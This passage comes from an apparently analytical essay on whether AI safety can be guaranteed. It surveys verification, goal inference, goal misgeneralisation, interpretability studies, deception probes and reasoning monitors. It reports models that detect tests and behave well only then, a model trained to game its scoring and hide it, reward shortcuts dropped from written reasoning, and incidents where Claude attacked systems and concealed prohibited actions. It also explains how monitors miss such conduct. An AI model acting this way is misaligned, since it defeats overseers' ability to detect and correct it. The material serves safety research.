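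They suggest getting the code either from an AI system that writes down what it has learned or from a second system that reverse-engineers the first. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the second approach for small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Their program converts a network into a machine with a finite number of states, then searches for simple formulas that describe how the machine moves between states. It produced correct Python code for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 failed to solve.

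By 2025, the emphasis had moved towards having AI write the code directly. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes "vericoding", in which a person writes a specification and a language model writes both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Success rates were 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Like ARIA's revised programme, vericoding requires no interpretability.

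It is unclear how much of a network's knowledge anyone can extract. Tegmark points out that cats can't code and that people can turn only a modest fraction of what they know into code. He conjectures that more intelligent systems can turn a larger fraction of their knowledge into code. But a car's ability to recognise pedestrians may depend on a vast number of visual details, and code that reproduced it might be as hard to verify as the network.

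Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property can be violated if no proof of it exists. This is correct for a fully specified digital system, because checking every state would prove any property that holds. But the proof may be too long to find or check, which is the problem compact proofs were meant to solve.

In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems to be verifiable. One commenter accepted that this could protect a program against attack, but doubted that it could show the program was harmless to others. A series of ordinary requests from the program might trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, so a proof would have to account for that server's code. Another commenter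 asked whether Omohundro claimed he could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. Omohundro answered that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI, which engineers can do without reverse-engineering the attacker.

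## Do guarantees about an agent's goals or honesty require access to its internals?

Engineers cannot establish what an agent is trying to do by observing its behaviour, and access to its internals helps only if they know how a goal would appear there. The guarantees so far have been about events and outputs, such as a crash, a forbidden payment or a wrong answer. The company with the accounts agent might prefer a guarantee that the agent isn't trying to mislead its manager, because this would also cover tricks that nobody thought to forbid.

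A goal here is a reward function that the agent's behaviour serves, which may differ from the one its designers used in training. Auditors can check an agent's financial report against the ledger, but this tests only whether the report is accurate. It doesn't establish whether the agent is honest, because an honest agent can be mistaken and a dishonest one can give a figure that happens to be right.

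### Many goals fit the same policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that an agent's behaviour maximises. Its main difficulty, identified in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), is that a single policy is optimal for many reward functions. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

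A larger family comes from choosing any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and defining

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the amount added on reaching a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function preserve the optimal policies.

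These differences are harmless while the environment stays the same, but they can matter a great deal when it changes. Suppose a drone flies north past a building, and the wind blows it into the building 5% of the time. Here are two possible rewards for that move:

| | Safe arrival | Crash | Average with 5% crashes | Average with 50% crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 0 | −100 | −5 | −50 |
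| Second reward | −10 | 90 | −5 | 40 |

In the light wind, the move has the same average reward under both reward functions, so the drone's behaviour can't reveal which one it is pursuing. In the strong wind, the first strongly discourages the move and the second encourages it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data determine only these averages, the average reward could be anything wherever the environment's dynamics have changed. The result requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads, as they do here.

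Watching the drone in both winds would separate these two rewards. Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that observers who can choose the environments can remove this kind of ambiguity, leaving only differences, such as scale, that never affect behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two suitably different environments are typically enough. But observers must also know how the agent turns rewards into actions, for instance that it always picks the best action.

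Without that knowledge, no number of environments is enough. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The paper proves that any reward fits any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce π. The planner could also choose the worst action instead of the best, so a drone that delivers every parcel may have the goal of delivering them, or it may have the opposite goal and a planner that always fails to achieve it.

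Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because these strange pairs are about as simple as any explanation of the policy can be. Armstrong and Mindermann were studying how to infer human preferences, but their argument applies to any policy. It assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so an engineer who uses white-box access only to calculate the drone's action in every state faces the same problem. To make progress, the engineer needs an assumption about the planner, or evidence about it from how the network computes its actions.

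### Two goals that agree in training

Engineers who train an agent know more than an outside observer, because they chose the reward and can measure how well the agent collects it, but this information doesn't determine the agent's goal. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a five-cell corridor and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always in cell 5 during training.

| Level | Position of the coin | Best move if the goal is the coin | Best move if the goal is cell 5 |
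|---|---|---|---|
| Every training level | cell 5 | right | right |
| New level | cell 1 | left | right |

Both goals predict the same behaviour on every training level, so even a million successes on those levels would not change their relative odds. Testing the agent on one new level with the coin in cell 1 would distinguish them.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which an agent remains capable in a new environment but appears to pursue a different reward from the one used in training. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left and avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the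 end of the level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right. They thought the agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava, and they saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

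More varied training greatly reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels was enough. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each level, and the agent then learned to find it anywhere. Neither fix required inspecting the network's internals, but the researchers had to know which two goals to separate.

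Even in this small game, it was hard to say what the agent's goal was. In one test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But its critic, a component that estimates future reward to guide training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. An engineer who took the critic's estimates as the agent's goal would have expected it to stop there. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that the internal state of another CoinRun agent did not represent the coin at all.

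### An agent that behaves well only when tested

Moving the coin made the CoinRun agent's fault obvious. An agent that can recognise a test and behaves well only then is harder to detect. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term "normative indistinguishability" for cases where such an agent produces the same evidence as one with the intended goal.

The theorem makes three assumptions. Testers observe only a finite set of situations. Agents can respond to cues z that are more common in tests than in deployment, or the reverse. And two possible agents act identically in every situation the test can produce but differently elsewhere. For given cues, the probability of a test record is a product over its steps,

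P(record) = ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | earlier steps) · π(aᵢ | earlier steps, oᵢ, z),

where oᵢ is what the testers show the agent and aᵢ is its response. Every factor is the same for both agents, so no analysis of the records can tell them apart. The proof is short because the third assumption does most of the work. The theorem doesn't address how often training produces such agents.

To illustrate it, Santos-Grueiro simulated agents that cross a 10 × 10 grid containing lava. The test layouts always had guardrails, and the deployment layouts had them half the time. Each figure comes from 100,000 episodes:

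| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only when it detects guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The tests didn't reveal the difference because they always included the guardrails. In ten episodes with deployment layouts, the second agent would have had a 99.9% chance of failing at least once.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one label when its instructions stated it was being evaluated and another when they stated it was deployed. With the original instructions, it always gave the right label, even for requests it had not seen in training. With 2,880 reworded instructions, it was right only 15.9% of the time and gave the deployment label just once. So ordinary training can produce a model that behaves differently when tested, but this model's behaviour depended heavily on the exact wording.

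Testers can also limit how much an agent's behaviour differs between tests and deployment by making the two look more alike. Let R be whether the agent is in a test or in deployment, with each equally likely, and let Z be everything it observes. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2·I(Z; R)), where I(Z; R) is the mutual information, a measure of how much the observations reveal about R, calculated with natural logarithms. If I(Z; R) is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. This method requires no access to the agent's internals, but it only limits how much behaviour can change and doesn't identify the agent's goal.

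Santos-Grueiro argues that internal activity could provide the missing evidence. If s is the activity at some step of a test and h is what has happened so far, a sufficient condition for separating the two agents is that, for some h,

P(s | h, z, safe agent) ≠ P(s | h, z, test-dependent agent).

The paper assumes this condition without showing that it holds. It can fail even for two very similar networks. Suppose two drone policies both contain a neuron that outputs zero whenever guardrails are in view. In one policy, the neuron has no effect on the drone's actions, because the weight on its output is zero. In the other, it steers the drone towards a dangerous shortcut. If every test has guardrails, the neuron always outputs zero, and the two policies have identical activity at every step even though their weights differ.

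Two equally careful policies can have different internal activity simply because training started from different random weights, so a difference in internal activity does not necessarily reflect a difference in goals. Evaluators therefore need some interpretability, as well as white-box access, to tell which differences matter. They also usually have only one agent to examine, with no safe copy for comparison.

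### What competence reveals about the inside

Behaviour can reveal some of the information inside a capable agent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, and that evaluators can recover this model from the agent's choices. The result requires that the agent receives each goal as an input and that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

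Suppose evaluators want to know the probability P that the wind blows a drone east when it flies north from a certain cell. They ask it to return to the cell and fly north 100 times. With its first move, the drone must commit to one of two goals: being blown east at most r times, or more than r times. A perfect agent picks whichever is more likely. As r rises from 0 to 100, its choice switches from "more than r" to "at most r". If it switches at r = 30, 30 is the median number of times it would be blown east, so P is about 30%.

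The evaluators need only black-box access, provided they can give the agent goals of this kind. For imperfect agents, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence. With P = 30% and n = 101, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points for a perfect agent, and 9.2 points for one that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent. Rare events are harder to recover. With P = 0.1%, the bound for a perfect agent is about 0.45 points, more than four times P itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard and still be badly wrong about a rare gust.

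The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes a crash that destroys the drone. The agent must also observe the full state and plan more than one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent with only one-step goals does not have to contain a world model. But in an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered the world model with a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

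*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the theory to agents that see only part of their environment, sometimes act at random, and do well on average rather than on every goal. Suppose an agent bets on whether an event will follow a series of actions, and the event has an 80% chance of happening. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, its success rate is 0.8 − 0.6w. The best possible rate is 0.8, so the agent falls short of it by a fraction 0.75w. An average shortfall of 3% therefore means that the agent bets wrongly 4% of the time.

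Such bets can also show that the agent must have a memory. Suppose a drone inside a cloud sees only white on two flights, but given the wind it felt earlier, it is 80% likely to be blown east on one flight and 20% likely on the other. If the drone's memory doesn't distinguish the flights, it must bet the same way on both, and its average shortfall is 37.5%. A much smaller shortfall shows that its memory does distinguish them.

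A yes-or-no bet reveals only which outcome is more likely, so probabilities of 60% and 90% can lead to the same choice. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with known odds, and finds the odds at which it switches. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) is a parallel extension that also reduces the range of goals the agent must be able to handle.

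In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026), Nayebi argues that behavioural tests alone can establish something about an unfamiliar agent's internals. But these tests reveal only what their tasks require. Controlling a room's temperature, for example, doesn't require prediction, because a thermostat can do it by switching the heating on and off at a set point.

An agent's world model doesn't determine its goal. A drone with an accurate model of the wind could use it to avoid buildings or to hit them. Richens and colleagues' method recovers the world model from the agent's policy and a known goal. Finding an unknown goal is the task of inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a policy and a world model. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. An agent that deliberately did badly on the evaluators' goals would not meet the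 theorem's standard of competence, so the theorem would not apply to it.

These results could still help people judge an agent's honesty. If the accounts agent reliably makes many different decisions that depend on the cash balance, it must retain information about the balance. If it then reports a false balance, ignorance is a less plausible explanation. But the agent might have used that information incorrectly, so this doesn't prove that it was trying to mislead anyone.

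### Can a guarantee on outcomes replace one on goals?

Engineers do not need a guarantee about an agent's goals when they can specify the bad outcome and prevent it under every policy, as an absolute shield does. A guarantee that a drone's goal is to avoid buildings would not rule out a collision, because the drone could still misjudge the wind, so engineers would also have to show that it is competent enough to achieve its goal.

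Goals matter more when the specification is incomplete or the agent meets conditions that nobody modelled. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal may then be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. A correct account of the agent's goal could help people predict its behavior in these cases, but a list of forbidden events can't.

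Designers can sometimes replace a guarantee about an agent's goals with one about outcomes. If the accounts agent can pay a supplier only when the manager approves and the supplier is in a register the agent can't edit, it can't get money to an unlisted supplier through a misleading report alone. But the manager may also use the agent's reports to decide whom to hire or which product to drop, and a register can't be used to check whether the agent is steering those decisions.

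## Does looking inside find faults that testing misses?

Looking inside a network has exposed at least one fault that ordinary testing missed, but more often it has helped explain faults that tests had already found. It has never shown that no faults remain. The most detailed studies of reinforcement learning agents involve mazes and puzzles, where researchers can compare what they read in the network with what the agent does next.

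### A target that researchers could move

In one of their experiments on goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the agent's 3.5-million-parameter network to find out what the agent was aiming for.

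The researchers first tried to predict the agent's behaviour. In about 5,000 mazes, they found the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide, and predicted which way the agent would go. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from that square to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". This prediction needed only black-box access.

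The researchers then looked at the activity about halfway through the network, which forms 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that works as a rough map of the maze. In 11 of the channels, they saw a patch of high activity that followed the cheese. To test this, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in a different maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred move at the dividing square changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move still changed in 11% of cases, so the channels also carry some other information.

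Changing one number out of 32,768 often sent the agent to a chosen part of the maze and made it ignore the real cheese. But the change sometimes had no effect, and squares far from the agent's usual route to the corner were harder to target. The researchers scored each attempt by the typical probability of the right move at each step of the direct route. In small mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. An agent with a 0.695 chance of the right move at each of ten steps would make all ten correctly less than 3% of the time.

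Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any of these changes, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers did not find. An engineer who monitored only the 11 channels could therefore miss something that affects the agent's choice. The study also didn't discover the fault, which Langosco and colleagues had already found by moving the cheese. It located part of the cause and gave researchers partial control over the agent, but it didn't establish an upper limit on how often the agent would go to the wrong place.

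### Reading a plan before the agent acts

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull a box back, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Networks built to a 2019 design called DRC play the game well and solve more puzzles when they have extra time before their first move. This suggests they plan ahead, but a good set of habits might produce the same behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network.

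The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own steps. Each probe had only 160 parameters and read the activity at one position in the network's internal map. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, so the information probably came from the network's own calculations. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent appeared to drop routes that were blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, its plans became more accurate.

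To check that the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and 200 in which it could push a box a short or a long way round. The agent normally chose the short way. The researchers then altered its internal activity to mark the short way as unused and point towards the long one. As a comparison, they made random changes of similar size:

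| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | After random changes | Box goes the long way | After random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had already found similar plans in another network of this design. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) worked out much of how such a network builds its plans. Many of the network's channels directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later. The researchers also traced how the network's weights extend a path from one square to the next.

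A readable plan could warn engineers before an agent does something irreversible. But the plans that Bush and colleagues decoded often had gaps, and even in the best layer, about a fifth of their attempts to redirect a box failed. In Sokoban, engineers know the rules and nothing is random, so they can also get this warning by running a copy of the agent ahead of time, without reading the network. A readable plan would be more useful for a drone in gusty wind or an agent that deals with people, because nobody can simulate those surroundings exactly.

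### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a large language model, so researchers sometimes plant one and see who can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that guides training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, and did not find it.

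This result is weak evidence for the value of internal access. If all four teams had been equally likely to be the one that failed, there would still have been a one in four chance of it being the team without access. The successful teams also had the training data, which contained clues to the objective. And the researchers could get the model to reveal information about its objective by writing the first words of its answer, which requires no understanding of the network.

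*AuditBench* (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale, with an AI investigator in place of the human teams. It includes 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that direct questions do not reveal. Tools for inspecting the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other language models to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator. Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour, so success rates on planted faults may not apply to faults that arise by accident.

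In January 2026, the *Alignment Science Blog* described a test of Anthropic's pre-release audits on models trained to sabotage the company openly. The audits could catch an overt saboteur, but a model that hides its intentions would be a harder test.

### A model that recognised its tests

The clearest case of a fault that ordinary tests missed comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

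Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns a similar problem, but here researchers used the model's internals to make the tests informative again. They still measured misbehaviour by watching what the model did.

The 8% comes from tests that put the model in situations chosen to provoke misbehaviour, so it does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate without any awareness might be higher. Altering a network's activity can also cause misbehaviour absent from the original network. Comparisons with random changes, like those in the Sokoban study, help researchers separate these effects.

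### Probes as monitors

Engineers can also use a probe to monitor a model while it works and flag signs of deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such probes on a language model with 70 billion parameters. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in the test sets. The researchers judged this promising, but not good enough for a robust defence.

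Suppose a company runs a probe like this on its accounts agent, which writes 100,000 reports, of which 100 are misleading. With a 1% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reports | 95 | 5 |
| Honest reports | 999 | 98,901 |

Fewer than one alarm in eleven is real, so an alarm alone doesn't prove that the agent was trying to mislead anyone. The probe is still useful, because auditors can find 95 of the 100 misleading reports by checking 1,094 reports instead of 100,000. They could lower the threshold to catch more misleading reports, but they would have more false alarms to check.

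These rates could be much worse outside the test sets. The probe learned from examples that researchers had labelled as honest or deceptive, and an agent might mislead people in a way that looks different internally. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and adds that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

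### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. The model uses this text in its later calculations, and people can read it without special tools, so it gives a partial view of the model's internals. But the text may leave out things that influenced the model's decision, and training can make such omissions more common.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the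 reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the written reasoning would have missed about one in nine at the start of training and more than one in three at the end. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

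Models can also leave things out of their written reasoning without this kind of pressure. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

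### How much to rely on internals

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A deceptive model could give testers the answers they want, but the calculations behind those answers would probably be harder to disguise. Amodei therefore hoped for something like a brain scan for AI models that would be highly likely to reveal tendencies such as deception or power-seeking. Anthropic wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

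Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once held a similar view but argued against it in 2025. Nanda agrees that a model can fool tests of its behaviour, but thinks the problems with reading its internals are just as serious. Current tools capture only part of a network's activity and introduce errors. It is also very hard to prove that a model has no deceptive tendencies, because researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

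One reply is that researchers could run only the parts of a model that they understand and discard the rest. If the reduced model still worked well, any deceptive mechanism in the discarded parts could do no harm. This would require much more complete explanations than anyone has produced for a large model. Nanda also worries that many small parts could each look harmless and still combine into something dangerous.

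Nanda recommends several imperfect layers of defence, including interpretability. Testers can read a model's written reasoning, or edit it so that the model concludes it is not in a test. They can ask many copies of a model the same question, without letting them coordinate their answers, and look for inconsistencies. They can also set traps that give a model an apparently safe opportunity to misbehave. Nanda does not expect these methods, alone or together, to be highly reliable against an AI far more intelligent than people, but thinks they could make earlier systems safer.

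Anthropic has since moved closer to this view. In the December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities, Lindsey describes monitors already in production that read internal activity, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team also investigates incidents, including cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which its behaviour may not reveal. They are much easier than showing in advance that nothing will go wrong, because the investigator already knows that something did.

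In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is still an open problem when safety requires mechanistic understanding. They also warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence. A company might release a model because its internals looked clean, when it would have been more careful had it not inspected them.

### When detection could support a guarantee

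A monitor with a measured error rate provides evidence about an agent. To turn this into a guarantee, engineers need a limit on the monitor's misses that holds during deployment, and a response that prevents the harm. If the system blocks every action the monitor flags, then on any one occasion

P(harm) = P(agent attempts harm) × P(monitor misses it, given an attempt).

If the monitor misses at most 5% of attempts at harm, the risk on any given occasion is at most 5%, even if the agent always attempts harm. If engineers also know that the agent attempts harm on at most one occasion in a thousand, the risk is at most 0.005%.

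Engineers need examples to set an upper limit on a monitor's miss rate. By the earlier formula for testing, a monitor that catches all of 60 randomly chosen examples has a miss rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. Engineers can collect that many examples of a driverless car meeting snow, because they can recognize snow and know where to find it. For deception, they mostly have examples that researchers planted or prompted, so the limit applies to real deception only if the monitor catches it at least as reliably as it catches those examples.

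How the company responds to an alarm also affects the guarantee. Suppose an agent makes 50 harmful attempts, and the monitor independently misses each with probability 5%. If the company blocks the flagged attempts but lets the agent continue, there is a 92% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If the company shuts the agent down at the first alarm, the agent can do harm only if the monitor misses its first attempt, so the risk is 5%. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company would also shut down an honest agent about once in every 100 reports.

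Adding another monitor helps only if it catches attempts that the first one misses. Two monitors that each miss 5% of attempts would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but still 5% if they missed the same ones. Engineers therefore have to measure the two together. Old measurements are especially unreliable after training that penalised the agent for setting off an alarm, since it may have learned to avoid the alarm without giving up the behaviour.

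For a small network, a proof could replace these measurements. A simple probe is one more weighted sum, so a verifier can analyse it together with the policy and a model of the environment. Engineers could then try to prove that, for every starting point in some set, the probe raises an alarm at least three steps before any collision. If they succeed, and a backup controller can always stop the drone within three steps, the drone won't crash from any of those starting points, provided the environment model is right.

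## What cannot be guaranteed even with full access to the internals?

Even with access to complete code and weights, no program can decide for every possible agent whether it is safe. This limit comes from the theory of computation, and there are several ways around it. A dishonest supplier can also plant faults in a network that nobody can find from its weights in any realistic amount of time. That limit comes from cryptography and applies to interpretability as much as to testing.

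### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Likewise, no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will behave safely.

No checker can read any agent's code and always report correctly whether the agent would ever crash its drone. If one existed, we could use it to determine whether any program M stops on an input i. We would write an agent that hovers safely while running M on i one step at a time, and flies into the nearest building if M ever stops. This agent is safe exactly when M never stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

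Full access to an agent's code doesn't guarantee that a checker can tell whether the agent is safe, even though the code can be short and readable. If an agent searches for a counterexample to an unsettled mathematical conjecture and acts unsafely only if it finds one, someone who understood every line of its code still wouldn't know whether it was safe.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. The paper assumes that people have already written a judge, a function that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A verifier must then decide whether an AI model's outputs always satisfy the judge. Any proposed verifier fails on a model that runs the verifier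 on its own code, then produces an unacceptable output if approved and behaves well if rejected.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof requires unlimited memory and running time, which no real computer has. Melo and colleagues reply that checking every state of one computer would take a much bigger computer, which would itself be unchecked. But they accept that the question is decidable for a fixed network, because a network with L bits of input has only 2^L possible inputs. Verifiers don't have to try them all, but the problem is still NP-hard. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, because the running time grows only polynomially when that number is bounded.

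Even when a network is fixed, it can be undecidable whether the system it controls ever reaches a given state. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove this for an environment that only returns the network's output as its next input. The network's three inputs hold a line number and two counters. At each step, the network carries out one line of a simple program and updates the counters. Because the counters can grow without limit, the system can perform any computation, so deciding whether it ever reaches a given state amounts to solving the halting problem. With finite-precision numbers, the counters have a maximum, so the system has finitely many states.

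Engineers can also give up exact answers and use a checker that may answer "don't know", which Rice's theorem does not rule out. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), nonlinear motion makes the safety question undecidable whatever the controller, so its method overestimates the set of reachable states, as the closed-loop verifiers described earlier do. If the overestimate includes an unsafe state, the method cannot determine whether the system is safe.

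The theorem also allows a proof about a particular agent, though it rules out a test that works for all agents. For example, an engineer can easily prove that a program that always brakes never accelerates. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems from components with proven properties, joined by operations that preserve those properties. They warn that putting a language model in a loop can break such a guarantee, because the loop may never end, and suggest adding a counter that forces it to stop.

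Engineers can make an agent's actions safe without deciding whether the agent was already safe. Shields do this, and Melo and colleagues describe a simpler wrapper that replaces any output a judge rejects. The wrapper works for any model that always produces an answer.

### Claims of wider impossibility

Agents that modify themselves seem to pose a harder problem. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject every other update, since an update can be good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. A random gate can't do this either if its chance of error must stay below one third. They checked their main theorems by computer.

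The result concerns gates that accept every good update and reject every bad one. A gate can avoid accepting bad updates by rejecting everything, or by requiring a valid proof of improvement with each proposal. Both kinds of gate reject some good updates, which may be acceptable for the sake of safety.

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees for a score that a program can compute in a limited time, if the number of proposals is limited. But this score may differ from the true score, which reflects what people care about. The paper constructs a chain of updates in which every update raises the computable score and lowers the true one. For example, if a company rated drone software on simulated ten-minute flights, each new version could do better in the first ten minutes and worse afterwards.

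*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues more broadly that no system can be both generally intelligent and certifiably safe over time. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can check one system on fixed, finite hardware, but replies to Melo and colleagues that a guarantee must cover every finite configuration the system might adopt. The reply cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no program can decide which logical statements hold in all finite structures. However, the theorem again rules out only a general test. Many particular statements about all finite structures can be proved, and the earlier proof for shields holds on a grid of any size.

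Gumbau Mezquita next applies Rice's theorem to self-modification and concludes that safety can be certified to last only if the system's behaviour eventually stops changing. This doesn't follow, because although no program can predict for every system whether its next change will be safe, engineers can prove it for a system designed to allow such a proof. A shielded drone could retrain its network every night for years, and the shield's proof would cover each new policy. Gumbau Mezquita regards such containment as a sacrifice of generality, and the drone does lose the freedom to rewrite its shield, but it can keep learning.

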